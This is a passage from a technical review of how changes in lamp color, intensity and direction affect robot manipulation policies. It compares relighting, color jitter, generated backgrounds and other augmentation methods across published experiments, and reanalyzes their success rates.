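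Most failures under changed light began with a misplaced grasp. The gripper closed without securing the cube, and the arm then went through the stacking motion empty. The policy still produced movements in the right order, but it located the cube incorrectly.

The position errors support this account. For the red cube, the average error was 11.8 mm in the reference light and 15.6 mm with less blue, and the policy placed the cube in 80% of attempts in both cases. With weaker lamps on the right, the error rose to 26.9 mm and success fell to 55%. With half the light, the error was 24.6 mm and success was 50%. For example, a gripper that opens 8 cm wide around a 5 cm cube would have 15 mm to spare on each side when centered, so it could absorb a 12 mm sideways error but not one of 27 mm.

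Jin and colleagues report that position error correlates with success at each stage. Across the twelve entries in the table, the correlation is only −0.34. The success rates for the later cubes obscure part of the relationship because they include attempts that had already lost the red cube, which can't complete the stack however well the robot grasps the green one. When each rate counts only attempts that had succeeded up to that stage, the correlation is −0.70.

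| Light | Red cube placed | Green cube, after red | Blue cube, after green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (purple) | 16 of 20 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 14 |
| Blue light halved | 16 of 20 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 8 |
| Right-side lamps halved | 11 of 20 | 6 of 11 | 2 of 6 |
| All light halved | 10 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

The color shift reduced success only at the green cube. This makes sense for the red cube, whose appearance depends mostly on red light, which stayed the same. The green cube was already very dark, and the little light it reflected may have been largely blue. Jin and colleagues note that the color shift affected the green cube's position error most, which is true in millimeters. Relative to the reference light, the blue cube's error grew more, by a factor of 2.2 compared with 1.7 for the green cube, but the policy located the blue cube so accurately under the reference light that the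 increase did not reduce success.

Weakening the light on the right side raised the error more evenly, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.5 for every cube. One would expect this if the policy judged position partly from shading, which changed on all the cubes alike.

Position error doesn't fully explain the placement results. The blue cube's error was 15.2 mm with weaker lamps on the right and 15.8 mm with half the light, yet the policy placed the cube in 2 of 6 attempts in the first case and 4 of 5 in the second. There were very few attempts, but the policy also has to judge where the stack is, and the table gives position error only for the grasp.

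Measuring the error in millimeters is still better than having someone name the cause of each failure. In Cowling's dim-room experiment, failures to grip the ball rose from 6 to 10 in low light, which could easily be chance, and the diffusion policy's two low-light blocks had different mixes of failure labels. A measured distance can also reveal a small loss of accuracy before it lowers the success rate. The red cube's extra 4 mm of error under the color shift may be an example. But Jin and colleagues report only averages, and without the spread between attempts, readers can't tell whether the 4 mm is more than noise.

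## Training on relit images: which lighting failures it removes

Jin and colleagues created new lighting for RoboLight by adding together recordings of the same motion, and LIBERO-Plus replayed recorded motions in a simulator under new lamps. Most real demonstrations allow neither method because the robot performed each one only once, under one set of lamps. Relighting works on these recordings by estimating how the images would have looked under other lamps, while keeping the recorded actions unchanged.

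Before RoboLight, *Physically-based Lighting Augmentation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang et al., 2025) applied relighting to demonstrations on a real arm and compared it with color jitter under six new lights.

### From one frame to a relit episode

The method starts with the first frame $I_0$ of a demonstration from a fixed camera. A pretrained network estimates five properties at every pixel: the surface's own color (albedo), its roughness, how metallic it is, which way it faces and how far it is from the camera. A single photograph doesn't settle these, so the method renders an image from the estimates, compares it with the photograph and adjusts the estimates to minimize

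$$\mathcal{L}_p = \mathcal{L}_{re} + \delta\,\mathcal{L}_{cons}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{re}$ measures the difference between the two images, $\mathcal{L}_{cons}$ measures how far the estimates have moved from the network's original ones, and $\delta$ sets the balance.

The new light comes from an environment map, an image that records how much light arrives from each direction. The relit frame is

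$$I_0^* = \int_\Omega \mathcal{M}(\omega)\,\lambda(\omega)\,(\omega \cdot N)\,d\omega$$

Here $\lambda(\omega)$ is the light from direction $\omega$, $\mathcal{M}(\omega)$ describes how the surface reflects it, including highlights, and $N$ is the direction the surface faces. The product $\omega \cdot N$ is the $\cos\theta$ of the simple image formula, and the integral adds up light from all directions in front of the surface. Once the five properties are known, the same frame can be relit with any number of maps.

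A video model, Stable Video Diffusion, then takes the relit first frame followed by the original frames and produces the whole episode in the new light. Its training data had included few robots, and at first it made them look like cartoons, so the researchers trained it further in two stages. They first trained it on pairs of simulated Factor World videos that show the same motion under different light. Then they distorted the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of real robot videos and trained the model to recover the originals.

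The Factor World pairs differ only in the color and strength of the ambient and diffuse light, and the distortions of the real videos are a form of color jitter, so neither stage includes a moving lamp. The published rendering formula also has no term for light blocked by an object. If the renderer follows the formula literally, the first frame gets new shading but no new cast shadows.

Jin and colleagues compared ten relit sequences with real recordings of the same motions, lit from the side by a blue LED panel. The relit images looked more evenly lit than the real ones and had weaker side shadows. They attribute this mainly to their environment map, which is only 32 × 16 pixels. Each pixel covers about 11 degrees, which would soften a shadow but not remove it, so the missing term and the training videos may also contribute.

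### Six lights on an xArm7

The test used a seven-joint xArm7 arm and one external camera. One task was to pick up a green plastic pear by suction and put it on a plate. The other was to grip a black square nut by its handle and fit it over a red peg. The researchers recorded 200 demonstrations per task under white light with almost no shadows.

They trained three versions of a small policy on these demonstrations. The basic version used only random cropping, which does not change the lighting. Another added color jitter. The third added relit images, made from ten of the demonstrations under six environment maps, for 260 episodes in total. None of these policies is a VLA or a diffusion policy.

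Three of the test lights represented everyday conditions: a side light with strong shadows, a blue highlight on part of the scene, and dim light. The other three were pure red, green and blue light at 4,600 lux. In the table, the first number is how many of the 20 rollouts had the arm reach the object, and the second is how many had it finish the task.

| Light | Task | Cropping only | Color jitter | Relit images |
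|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Pear | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Side | Nut | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 18 / 8 |
| Blue highlight | Pear | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 20 / 4 |
| Blue highlight | Nut | 0 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 20 / 9 |
| Dim | Pear | 20 / 10 | 18 / 2 | 20 / 8 |
| Dim | Nut | 19 / 11 | 19 / 9 | 20 / 16 |
| Red | Pear | 0 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Red | Nut | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| Green | Pear | 3 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
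| Green | Nut | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 20 / 2 |
| Blue | Pear | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 17 / 1 |
| Blue | Nut | 1 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 19 / 0 |

These counts follow from the published results, which give each success rate as a relative drop from the basic policy's rate under the training light. Under that light, the basic policy reached the object every time and finished the pear task 12 times and the nut task 17 times. One published drop, 0.92 for reaching the pear under side light, is impossible with 20 rollouts and a starting rate of 100%. It corresponds to one success if the researchers mistakenly divided by the 60% rate for finishing the task.

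Jin and colleagues report that training on relit images reduced the average drop by 40.1 points compared with cropping alone. That average weights reaching and finishing equally, and most of the gain is in reaching, which rose from 46 to 205 of 240 rollouts. Finished tasks rose from 21 to 48, and this comparison is more relevant to anyone who wants to use such a robot.

The three pure colors account for much of the difference. Under them, the policy trained on relit images reached the object in 106 of 120 rollouts but completed the task in only 3. It often stopped just above the object with the gripper open. The researchers suspect the cause was strong reflections from the 4,600-lux panel, which their relit images didn't reproduce.

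### What color jitter repairs and what it leaves

In lighting conditions other than dim light, jitter helped the policy find the object, increasing the number of reaches from 7 to 46 out of 200 rollouts. But the policy trained with jitter finished the task in none of those rollouts. In dim light, where the basic policy already coped fairly well, jitter lowered the number of finished tasks from 21 to 11 out of 40. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time. The policy trained with jitter may have been less accurate at grasping. Testing it under the training light would show whether it was, but the paper doesn't report that test.

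The limits of jitter are clearest under side light. Like a camera's exposure setting, jitter applies the same operation to every pixel, so it can't swap the bright and dark sides of a gray cube or move a shadow. Even so, the jitter policy reached the object in 9 of 40 rollouts under side light, compared with none for the basic policy, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps jitter made the policy depend less on exact brightness, which was enough to reach the object but not to grasp it.

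Jitter also imitates strongly colored lamps poorly. A gray pixel has equal red, green and blue values, and the usual four operations leave them equal. Under a pure red lamp, the same surface keeps its red value and loses the other two. Jitter therefore produces training images with red pears and purple pears, but never one with a gray table that has turned red. This may be why jitter helped unevenly under the pure colors, with 9 reaches for the nut under blue light and none for the pear. The mismatch would matter less for a slightly yellow household lamp.

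Training on relit images fixed some of the failures that remained after training with jitter. Under side light, the relit policy finished the nut task 8 times in 20, while the other two policies never did. But it reached the pear only once, compared with 6 times for the jitter policy. A flat black nut shows little shading under any light, while a round, shiny pear has a bright side, a dark side and a highlight. The relit policy may therefore have done worse on the pear because directional lighting was weak in the relit images. This is a guess, since there were only two objects and they also need different grippers.

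### IC-Light and a light that a prompt can name

IC-Light is an image model that relights a picture to match a written description. Jin and colleagues gave it the prompt "blue LED light" and ran it on each frame separately, since it doesn't process video. Its images resembled the real recordings less than those from their own method did, and the lighting varied more from frame to frame. They point out that IC-Light separates a picture into foreground and background, which suits portraits better than a robot's workspace. *RoHIL* also reports that IC-Light failed in pilot tests on indoor manipulation views.

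A later version of the xArm7 study also trained a policy on IC-Light's images. The policy did better under red, green and blue light than under the everyday lights, even though pure colors look like the more extreme change. The likely reason is that a prompt can describe pure colors almost completely. "Red light" sets the color of the whole image, and small errors in geometry hardly matter. "Light from the side" doesn't specify how high the lamp is or how dark the shadows are, so a model that processes each frame separately may render them differently each time. A blue highlight also has to fall on the right part of the table.

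If this explanation is right, IC-Light's advantage under pure colors should disappear when the colored lamp also casts strong shadows. The shadows in its side-lit images should also change direction within an episode, which researchers could measure without running the robot.

### Training for a light that is already known

The relit policy had an advantage over the other two because its six environment maps approximated the six test lights. The study therefore shows that a policy can adapt to a light that someone has already measured, but it provides little evidence about lights that nobody anticipated.

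In one of the study's smaller tests, the researchers relit the nut demonstrations under one, three, six or nine lights, always including red, and tested reaching under red light with ten rollouts each. Adding red alone raised the success rate for reaching from 0%, but adding many other lights lowered it again. The researchers suggest that the red images had become too small a share of the data. Varying the number of relit demonstrations from 10 to 100 made little difference.

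A fairer comparison would leave the test light out of the maps, or give the other policies the same information. For red light, the second option could be as simple as multiplying their training images by the lamp's color. If the tinted images worked as well as the relit ones, the geometry would not have helped under that lamp.

*RoHIL* addresses lighting that isn't known in advance. It starts from a policy trained by reinforcement learning with human corrections and relights the recorded wrist-camera video under four environment maps. When the real lighting was 60% of the way to the largest shift tested, the improved policy succeeded in 83 to 100% of rollouts on four tasks, including plugging in a USB connector. The policy trained with the original method, HIL-SERL, succeeded in 13 to 50%. With 60 rollouts per task, the difference is too large to be due to chance.

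On the USB task, training on relit images without further safeguards gave 57% success under shifted light and only 33% under the original light. HIL-SERL had reached 50% at the 60% shift with no relit images. Success rose to 100% under both lights only when the researchers mixed in many recordings in the original light and penalized the policy for drifting from its earlier behavior. The relit images did contribute, since removing them from one half of the training mix worsened results under new light. But the paper doesn't separate lamp color from lamp direction, and its "60%" can't be clearly translated into lux or degrees.

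Other methods build a 3D model of the scene from many small colored blobs, called Gaussians, and render new demonstrations from it. In *Novel Demonstration Generation with Gaussian Splatting Enables Robust One-Shot Manipulation* (2025), policies trained this way averaged more than 80% success under five lighting scenarios, well above policies trained on real demonstrations with color jitter. They also beat policies trained on generated demonstrations that varied only the objects' positions, but they were trained on 3,200 demonstrations with new lighting, while the position-only policies had 1,800.

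A 3D model doesn't guarantee realistic lighting. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) varies the lighting by scaling and shifting the colors of the blobs that make up its 3D model, and by adding noise. This changes overall contrast and brightness, much as color jitter does, but doesn't move shadows.

### RoboAug: new backgrounds, old light

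*RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) improved results under new light without relighting any training image. For each task, a person marks the relevant objects in one frame. Software finds them in the other demonstrations, cuts them out along with the arm and pastes them onto generated backgrounds, mostly wood and stone. A region-contrastive loss also trains the image encoder to represent the same object similarly in different images and different objects differently.

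Pasting objects onto new surfaces plausibly helps with lighting. The objects keep their original shading, but their shadows disappear with the old table unless the cutouts include them. A policy that has seen a pot without its shadow on hundreds of surfaces can't depend much on the shadow or the surface.

The researchers tested ten tasks on two robots under 20 unseen lighting conditions, some of which changed during the rollout. On one task, opening a pot and putting corn in it, RoboAug succeeded in 75% of rollouts, while GenAug, an earlier method that also generates new backgrounds, succeeded in 30%. If each rate comes from 20 rollouts, the paper's usual number, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. However, the researchers chose this task as their example, so the gap may be larger than on a typical task.

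It also doesn't give the two policies' success on that task under the original light, so how much each one lost when the light changed is unknown. RoboAug also beat GenAug on the same task by 15 points with ten distractors and by 12 points on new backgrounds. Part of its 45-point lead under new light is therefore probably due to a better policy in general, but the lead is large enough to suggest a benefit specific to light as well.

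Wang and colleagues credit the combination of new backgrounds and the region-contrastive loss. Their test of these components used two other tasks and changed background, distractors and light together:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Neither component | 15% |
| Region-contrastive loss only | 33% |
| New backgrounds only | 55% |
| Both | 68% |

Each rate comes from 40 rollouts. New backgrounds clearly helped, but the last step, from 22 to 27 successes, could be chance. The design doesn't isolate the cause of the lighting result, so any gain there might come entirely from the changed backgrounds or the distractors.

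The explanation also leaves out a third component, RoboAug's attention module, which weights parts of the image. Removing it lowered success from 68% to 15%, even with the other two components in place. If the GenAug policy lacked such a module, the comparison under 20 lights was partly a comparison of network designs.

The better evidence for generated backgrounds comes from simulation. On LIBERO-Plus's Object tasks, a policy without augmentation succeeded in 78.9% of rollouts under new light. RoboEngine-G, which also generates backgrounds but doesn't use the new loss by default, reached 85.5%, and RoboAug reached 89.6%. The paper gives no scores for the unaltered tasks, so even here some of the gain may be unrelated to lighting. Repeating the four-way test with only the lamps changed, and with a baseline under the original lamps, would show whether generated backgrounds help policies handle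 new light.

### ThinkingVLA under five lamp colors

*Thinking VLA* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for robustness to light. Before the VLA acts, it writes a short description of the next step, generates an image of how the scene should look afterwards, and writes a description of the movement needed to get there. The part of the model that produces the movement receives all of this and the current camera images.

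They tested it on a two-armed robot under blue, red, pink, green and warm-white LED light, with five rollouts per color on each of five tasks. The lamp lit the workspace evenly, so this was mainly a test of color. ThinkingVLA had the highest success rate on every task, but it was far from unaffected:

| Task | Standard light | Five lamp colors | Next-best model, five colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging lettered blocks | 90% | 48% | 32% |
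| Completing an equation with digit blocks | 90% | 68% | 56% |

The 42-point drop on the lettered blocks is too large to be chance, and it is evidence against the idea that VLAs generally tolerate color shifts. Both tasks require the robot to pick out particular blocks, and the lamps considerably changed how those blocks looked. The results combine all five lamp colors, so warm white, the only one common in homes, may have done little harm.

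Lu and colleagues attribute the model's lead partly to its image prediction. They trained the image predictor with augmented images, so they expect the predicted image to change less than the camera image when the lamp changes color. The model would then have a more consistent image to base its actions on.

The test doesn't isolate that cause. UP-VLA, a competing model, also predicts images but wasn't similarly robust. The researchers suggest that ThinkingVLA's written reasoning may have stabilized its predictions, which is a second possible cause. They tested removing the written reasoning and the image prediction only under standard light. The models also differed in their training data.

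ThinkingVLA's lead is also uncertain. With 25 rollouts per task, 48% against 32% means 12 successes against 8, and 68% against 56% means 17 against 14. Chance could easily produce either difference. On the equation task, ThinkingVLA already led π0.5 by 10 points in standard light, so its 12-point lead over the next-best model under colored light may not reflect any extra robustness.

If the proposed mechanism is correct, the predicted images should keep nearly normal colors when the lamp turns red. Retraining the image predictor without augmentation should remove the advantage, and giving the model a prediction made under white light should restore some of the lost success.

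## Why a policy may tolerate a color shift and fail when the light moves

Some of the experiments above fit the claim that a tint does less harm than a new light direction, and others contradict it. Where the difference appears, it could have several causes. A tint is mathematically easier to undo, and training may include recolored images but no new shadows. Cameras correct some tints automatically. Pretrained image encoders may also respond less to color than to shading, or a policy may use shadows to judge where things are. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they predict different results, so experiments can partly separate them.

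### One correction for a tint, none for a new direction

Suppose the only lamp in a room changes from white to slightly yellow. The linear value of color channel $c$ at pixel $x$ becomes

$$I'_c(x) = t_c\,I_c(x)$$

where $t_c$ is the lamp's new strength in that channel relative to its old strength. Because $t_c$ is the same at every pixel, dividing each channel by its own $t_c$ restores the original image. The same works for a gamma-encoded image, with $t_c^{1/2.2}$ in place of $t_c$.

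If the lamp moves instead, the new value is

$$I'_c(x) = m(x)\,I_c(x) \qquad m(x) = \frac{s'(x)\cos\theta'(x)}{s(x)\cos\theta(x)}$$

Here $\theta$ and $s$ are the angle and the shadow term from the image formula in the first section, and the primes mark their values after the move. The factor $m(x)$ depends on which way each surface faces and what blocks the light. When the lamp beside the gray cube drops from 80 to 45 degrees, even the best single brightness correction leaves one face 2.4 times too bright and the other 2.4 times too dark. In a new shadow, no correction works, because the image contains no light from the lamp to scale up.

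In RoboLight, Jin and colleagues made some of their existing recordings look overexposed, or dim and yellowish, by adjusting exposure and tone mapping for the whole image. But to get light from the front, rear, left and right, they had to switch on different lamps and have the robot repeat the motion.

However, the argument only shows that a policy *could* cancel a mild tint. When a policy is trained under one white lamp, the tint never varies in its training data, so training doesn't teach it to divide out the lamp's color. It may instead learn to associate the pear with a particular shade of green.

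The argument also fails for strong tints. If a lamp emits only 1% of its usual blue light, the whole blue channel falls within about the lowest 31 of 255 levels after gamma encoding. Scaling the channel back up also amplifies its noise. No correction can recover the color of a green object under pure red light.

This may be why the asymmetry does not appear in the later version of the xArm7 relighting study, *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In that version, policies trained with cropping or color jitter finished no task under either side light or pure colors.

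### Color jitter teaches a policy to ignore color

Color jitter shows a policy the same scene and the same correct action in many different colors, so exact color no longer helps it predict the action. But jitter leaves every shadow in place, so a policy trained with it but without relit images might tolerate tints and fail when the shadows move.

Watanabe and colleagues tested how jitter affects SmolVLA in LIBERO by training one version without augmentation and another with very strong jitter. The jitter allowed any hue, multiplied saturation by 0 to 4 and brightness by 0.2 to 3, and varied contrast and sharpness slightly.

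They then added a simulated spotlight with adjustable color, intensity, height and beam width. They either drew its settings at random or searched for harmful ones with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Each success rate comes from 500 rollouts:

| Suite and training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimized spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, no augmentation | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
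| Spatial, strong jitter | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| Object, no augmentation | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Object, strong jitter | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Long, no augmentation | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| Long, strong jitter | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

Jitter removed almost the entire loss, even though it changes the whole image at once and a spotlight lights part of the scene more than the rest. The policy apparently learned to disregard color and brightness and rely on outlines, which also helped when the light was uneven. Training on global changes can therefore help a policy handle a lighting change, although no global correction can undo one.

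This is still weak evidence about light direction. The spotlight always stayed above the same point and aimed at the center of the workspace, so only its height could change the angle of the light. The optimized spotlight also hurt the jitter-trained policy no more than a random spotlight did. If the search targeted the policy trained without augmentation, a search against the jitter-trained policy might find a more harmful spotlight.

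The jitter also had a drawback, because the policy trained with it seemed to hardly use color. It kept success rates of up to 90.5% on grayscale images. In tests on a real SO-101 arm, Watanabe and colleagues asked for either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. Under normal light, SmolVLA trained without augmentation succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials, and training with strong jitter lowered this to at most 48.8%. A policy that always grasped a ball but picked the color at random would score 50%.

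The alternative, ChromaGuard, jitters saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but not hue. The policy trained with it succeeded in 76 of 80 trials (95.0%) under normal light and 71 of 80 (88.8%) under a colored spotlight, a difference that could easily be chance. In this task, then, the policy didn't need hue jitter to cope with a colored lamp, and it could still tell red from blue.

Jitter can explain the behavior of other policies only if they were trained with it, which the lighting studies rarely document. *RawVLA* attributes the tolerance of π0 and related models to color changes to their image augmentation, but it didn't retrain the models without augmentation to check. Fei and colleagues describe the architecture and training of all ten models in LIBERO-Plus, including OpenVLA and π0, but don't list the augmentation for any of them. In RoboLight, Jin and colleagues trained their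 diffusion policy with default settings and don't say whether these include jitter. These studies don't establish whether OpenVLA, Octo, π0.5 or the original diffusion policy was trained with jitter, so it is a plausible but unproven explanation for their results.

Color jitter is probably far more common in training than images with new shadows, because jitter takes a few lines of code, while new shadows require a simulator, extra recordings or a relighting model. Fei and colleagues did include such images in their fine-tuning set, by replaying about 4,000 simulated trajectories under changed lighting.

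### White balance helps only with some tints

A camera's automatic white balance applies one color correction to the whole image, which may remove part of a tint before the image reaches the policy. But it estimates the lamp's color from the image, so a large red tablecloth can cause it to correct for red light that isn't there.

Real-robot tests provide little evidence of how much this matters. Cowling didn't measure the light's color in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, so that experiment can't settle the question. Watanabe and colleagues left automatic exposure and white balance on in all their physical tests, so they tested the camera and policy together, and the camera may partly explain ChromaGuard's small loss.

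White balance can't be the whole explanation, because some policies tolerate color changes that it hasn't corrected. *RawVLA* altered the white balance of simulated images, and this did comparatively little harm to π0's performance. In THE COLOSSEUM, strongly tinted lamps lowered the two 3D models' scores by only 5 to 10 points, even though the simulator presumably didn't correct the tint.

A direct test would run the same policy under a tinted lamp and under a moved lamp, using automatic and then locked white balance for each. If the policy tolerates the tint because the camera corrects it, locking the white balance should make the tint reduce performance more, but hardly change the effect of moving the lamp.

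### Pretrained encoders are not enough

Pretraining on millions of photographs exposes a vision encoder to objects under many lamps. The encoder's output might change less in response to a tint than to a shadow edge, because a shadow edge can look like the outline of an object. The lighting studies above don't test this, because they measure how often policies succeed and not how much the encoder's output changes.

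The choice of encoder leaves much of a policy's sensitivity to new light unexplained. OpenVLA-OFT_w starts from OpenVLA's weights, including its pretrained SigLIP and DINOv2 encoders, and neither model has a wrist camera. Yet under new light in LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA lost 72.1 points and OpenVLA-OFT_w lost only 27.1. The two models differ in how they generate actions and in their further training, which may also have changed the encoders.

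In the SmolVLA experiment, too, adding jitter protected the policy when pretraining alone did not. Both versions started from the same pretrained vision and language weights, but the one trained without augmentation fell from 89.4% to 7.8% on the Object suite under random spotlights. Pretraining may still help other models, as *COLOSSEUM V2* suggests for π0.5.

RoboLight's metadata includes the objects' positions, so a researcher could measure how lighting affects an encoder directly, without running a robot. They could train a simple linear model to predict those positions from the encoder's output under white light, then measure the model's error under other lights. This error would be more informative than the distance between two encoder outputs, because an output can change a lot in ways that don't affect the grasp. However, the stacking recordings vary only the light's color and the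 donut recordings vary only its direction, so comparing the effects of color and direction would also involve different objects.

### Shadows can tell a policy where an object is

A policy might also fail under a moved lamp because it had learned to use shadows. If an object is at height $h$ above the table and the lamp's elevation is $\phi$, the shadow lies a horizontal distance

$$d = \frac{h}{\tan\phi}$$

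from the point directly below the object. A policy that learned this relationship with the lamp at elevation $\phi_0$ would effectively estimate the height as

$$\hat h = d\,\tan\phi_0 = h\,\frac{\tan\phi_0}{\tan\phi}$$

Suppose a policy has learned to judge a spoon's height above the table from the horizontal distance $d$ between the spoon and its shadow, with the lamp always 60 degrees above the horizontal. If the lamp drops to 30 degrees, $d$ triples, and the policy would judge a spoon 3 cm above the table to be 9 cm above it. Tinting the lamp leaves $d$ unchanged, so the policy would still judge the height correctly.

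A cruder shortcut, treating an object and its shadow as one dark shape, would cause sideways errors. With the lamp at 45 degrees, a 5 cm cube casts a 5 cm shadow, so a policy using this shortcut in an overhead view would aim 2.5 cm to one side of the cube's center. It can learn to correct for that offset during training, but if the lamp then moves to the opposite side, the same correction leaves its aim 5 cm off. Fei and colleagues show failures of this general kind in LIBERO-Plus and attribute them to shadows from a moved light source. An experimenter could test this explanation by recording the direction of each missed grasp and checking whether it reverses when the lamp changes sides. RoboLight reports the size of the misses but not their direction.

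Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing shadows alone. Their VLA put a spoon on a towel far less often when they removed the shadows. They suggest that without a shadow the spoon seems to float, so the policy can't tell whether the spoon is touching the towel. But in the version without shadows, they also pasted the objects onto a photograph, as SimplerEnv does. This may have changed reflections and other details, so the loss can't be attributed to shadows alone.

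Removing shadows also tests something different from moving them. When an object touches the table, its shadow meets it at the point of contact wherever the lamp is. A policy that uses shadows only to detect contact could therefore fail when they disappear but still work after the lamp moves.

Hard-edged shadows did even more harm than removing the shadows, so an unfamiliar shadow can be worse than none. Zhu and colleagues note that strong directional light also produces hard shadows, so replacing a large ceiling panel with a bare bulb could hurt performance even if the light comes from the same direction.

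SmolVLA, by contrast, kept working in LIBERO when shadows were added at test time. Watanabe and colleagues trained it with shadows and reflections switched off, then switched both on for every test, including those in normal light. It still succeeded in 81.2% of rollouts on the Spatial suite and 89.4% on the Object suite. They report no test with shadows off, so the new shadows may have lowered its success rate. Perhaps SmolVLA had never learned to depend on shadows because its LIBERO training images contained none. The policies that Zhu and colleagues tested use a dataset recorded on real robots, where shadows are a usable cue.

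Evidence from real homes is also mixed. *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023) describes a robot that failed to open an air fryer when its own arm cast a strong shadow, but pulled a table despite strong shadows. These are single examples, and the tasks differ in much more than lighting, but they suggest that a shadow's effect depends on what the robot has to find or grasp.

Not all failures under new light come from misjudged positions. In the relighting study, policies trained with cropping, jitter or IC-Light images often went straight to the plate or peg without touching the pear or nut. A misread shadow can't explain an error that large. The policies may have failed to detect the object, or behaved as if they had already picked it up.

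### Color tasks, precise tasks and a prediction that mostly fails

If tints mainly make objects harder to identify and new light directions mainly make them harder to locate, a policy should do worse under tints when the task depends on color, and worse under new light directions when the task needs a precise grasp.

*ThinkingVLA* (2026) provides some support for the idea that a policy may tolerate a color shift. Every model it tested did notably worse on the two block tasks under colored light, but the lamps may have made the letters and digits on the blocks hard to read instead of confusing the policy about color. The experiment did not move a lamp, so it cannot compare a color shift with a change in the light's position.

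Results from other studies contradict the prediction:

| Study | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLight, stacking colored cubes | Weaker blue light does the most harm | Weaker light from the right did more |
| RoboLight, all three tasks | Color matters little for dark or silver objects | Color shifts gave the most consistent drop |
| ChromaGuard under colored spotlights | Choosing a ball by color is harder than picking up the only ball | 88.8% when choosing by color, 67.5% when color didn't matter |
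| Relighting study under side light | Fitting a nut over a peg suffers more than putting a pear on a plate | The relit policy finished 8 of 20 nut rollouts and no pear rollouts |

Each of these contradictions has a possible explanation. Stacking requires precise grasps as well as color recognition, so a strong effect of light direction isn't surprising. ChromaGuard's policy learned to choose between balls from 240 demonstrations but learned the simpler task from only 50. The nut and the pear required different grippers, and the relit training images had weak side shadows. The prediction may therefore still be right when everything else is equal, but it doesn't account for which tasks fail in the published experiments.

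Precision seems to make a task sensitive to lighting in general, not just to its direction. The policy trained on relit images usually reached the object under pure colors but almost never finished the task. A small test in the same study suggests that fine manipulation depends on both color and the way surfaces reflect light. Before relighting the training images, Jin and colleagues replaced one estimated surface property at a time with a constant value. They then tried the nut task ten times in dim light:

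| Estimated property replaced | Reached the nut | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 |
| Surface color | 8 | 0 |
| Roughness | 10 | 0 |
| Metallic quality | 10 | 4 |

Roughness affects how sharp a highlight is. When the training images used the wrong roughness values, the policy could still reach the nut but couldn't finish the task. The wrong values may also have made the images less realistic overall, so the test doesn't prove that the policy used highlights to guide its grasp.

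### A pattern in some policies, not an established rule

Some policies tolerate color shifts better than changes in light direction on some tasks, but this has not been established as a general rule. The mathematical argument for it is sound for mild, uniform tints, and strong color jitter can clearly make a policy insensitive to color. But the direct comparison in RoboLight covers only one diffusion policy per task and 20 rollouts per light, and the results differ across its three tasks. The tests with pure colors show no such difference between color and direction. The evidence that moved shadows mislead policies comes mainly from individual failures and from experiments that removed or sharpened the shadows.

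Many benchmarks change the color and direction of light together, so their results can't separate the two effects. *Labimus* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for humanoid robots, tests lighting separately from texture, but its lighting test varies the color temperature from 3,000 to 7,000 K, multiplies the intensity by 0.4 to 1.6 and turns each light by up to 60 degrees.

If the software draws these settings independently and saves them for every rollout, researchers could still separate their effects without running new tests. They could fit a model such as

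$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_B B + \beta_D D$$

where $P$ is the chance of success and $C$, $B$ and $D$ measure how far the color, brightness and direction are from the training light. The coefficients $\beta_C$, $\beta_B$ and $\beta_D$ give the effect of each. A kelvin and a degree aren't comparable units, so the fair comparison is between the losses across ranges that a real room would produce. A 60-degree turn is a large change for a ceiling lamp, while 3,000 to 7,000 K covers roughly the range from warm bulbs to daylight.
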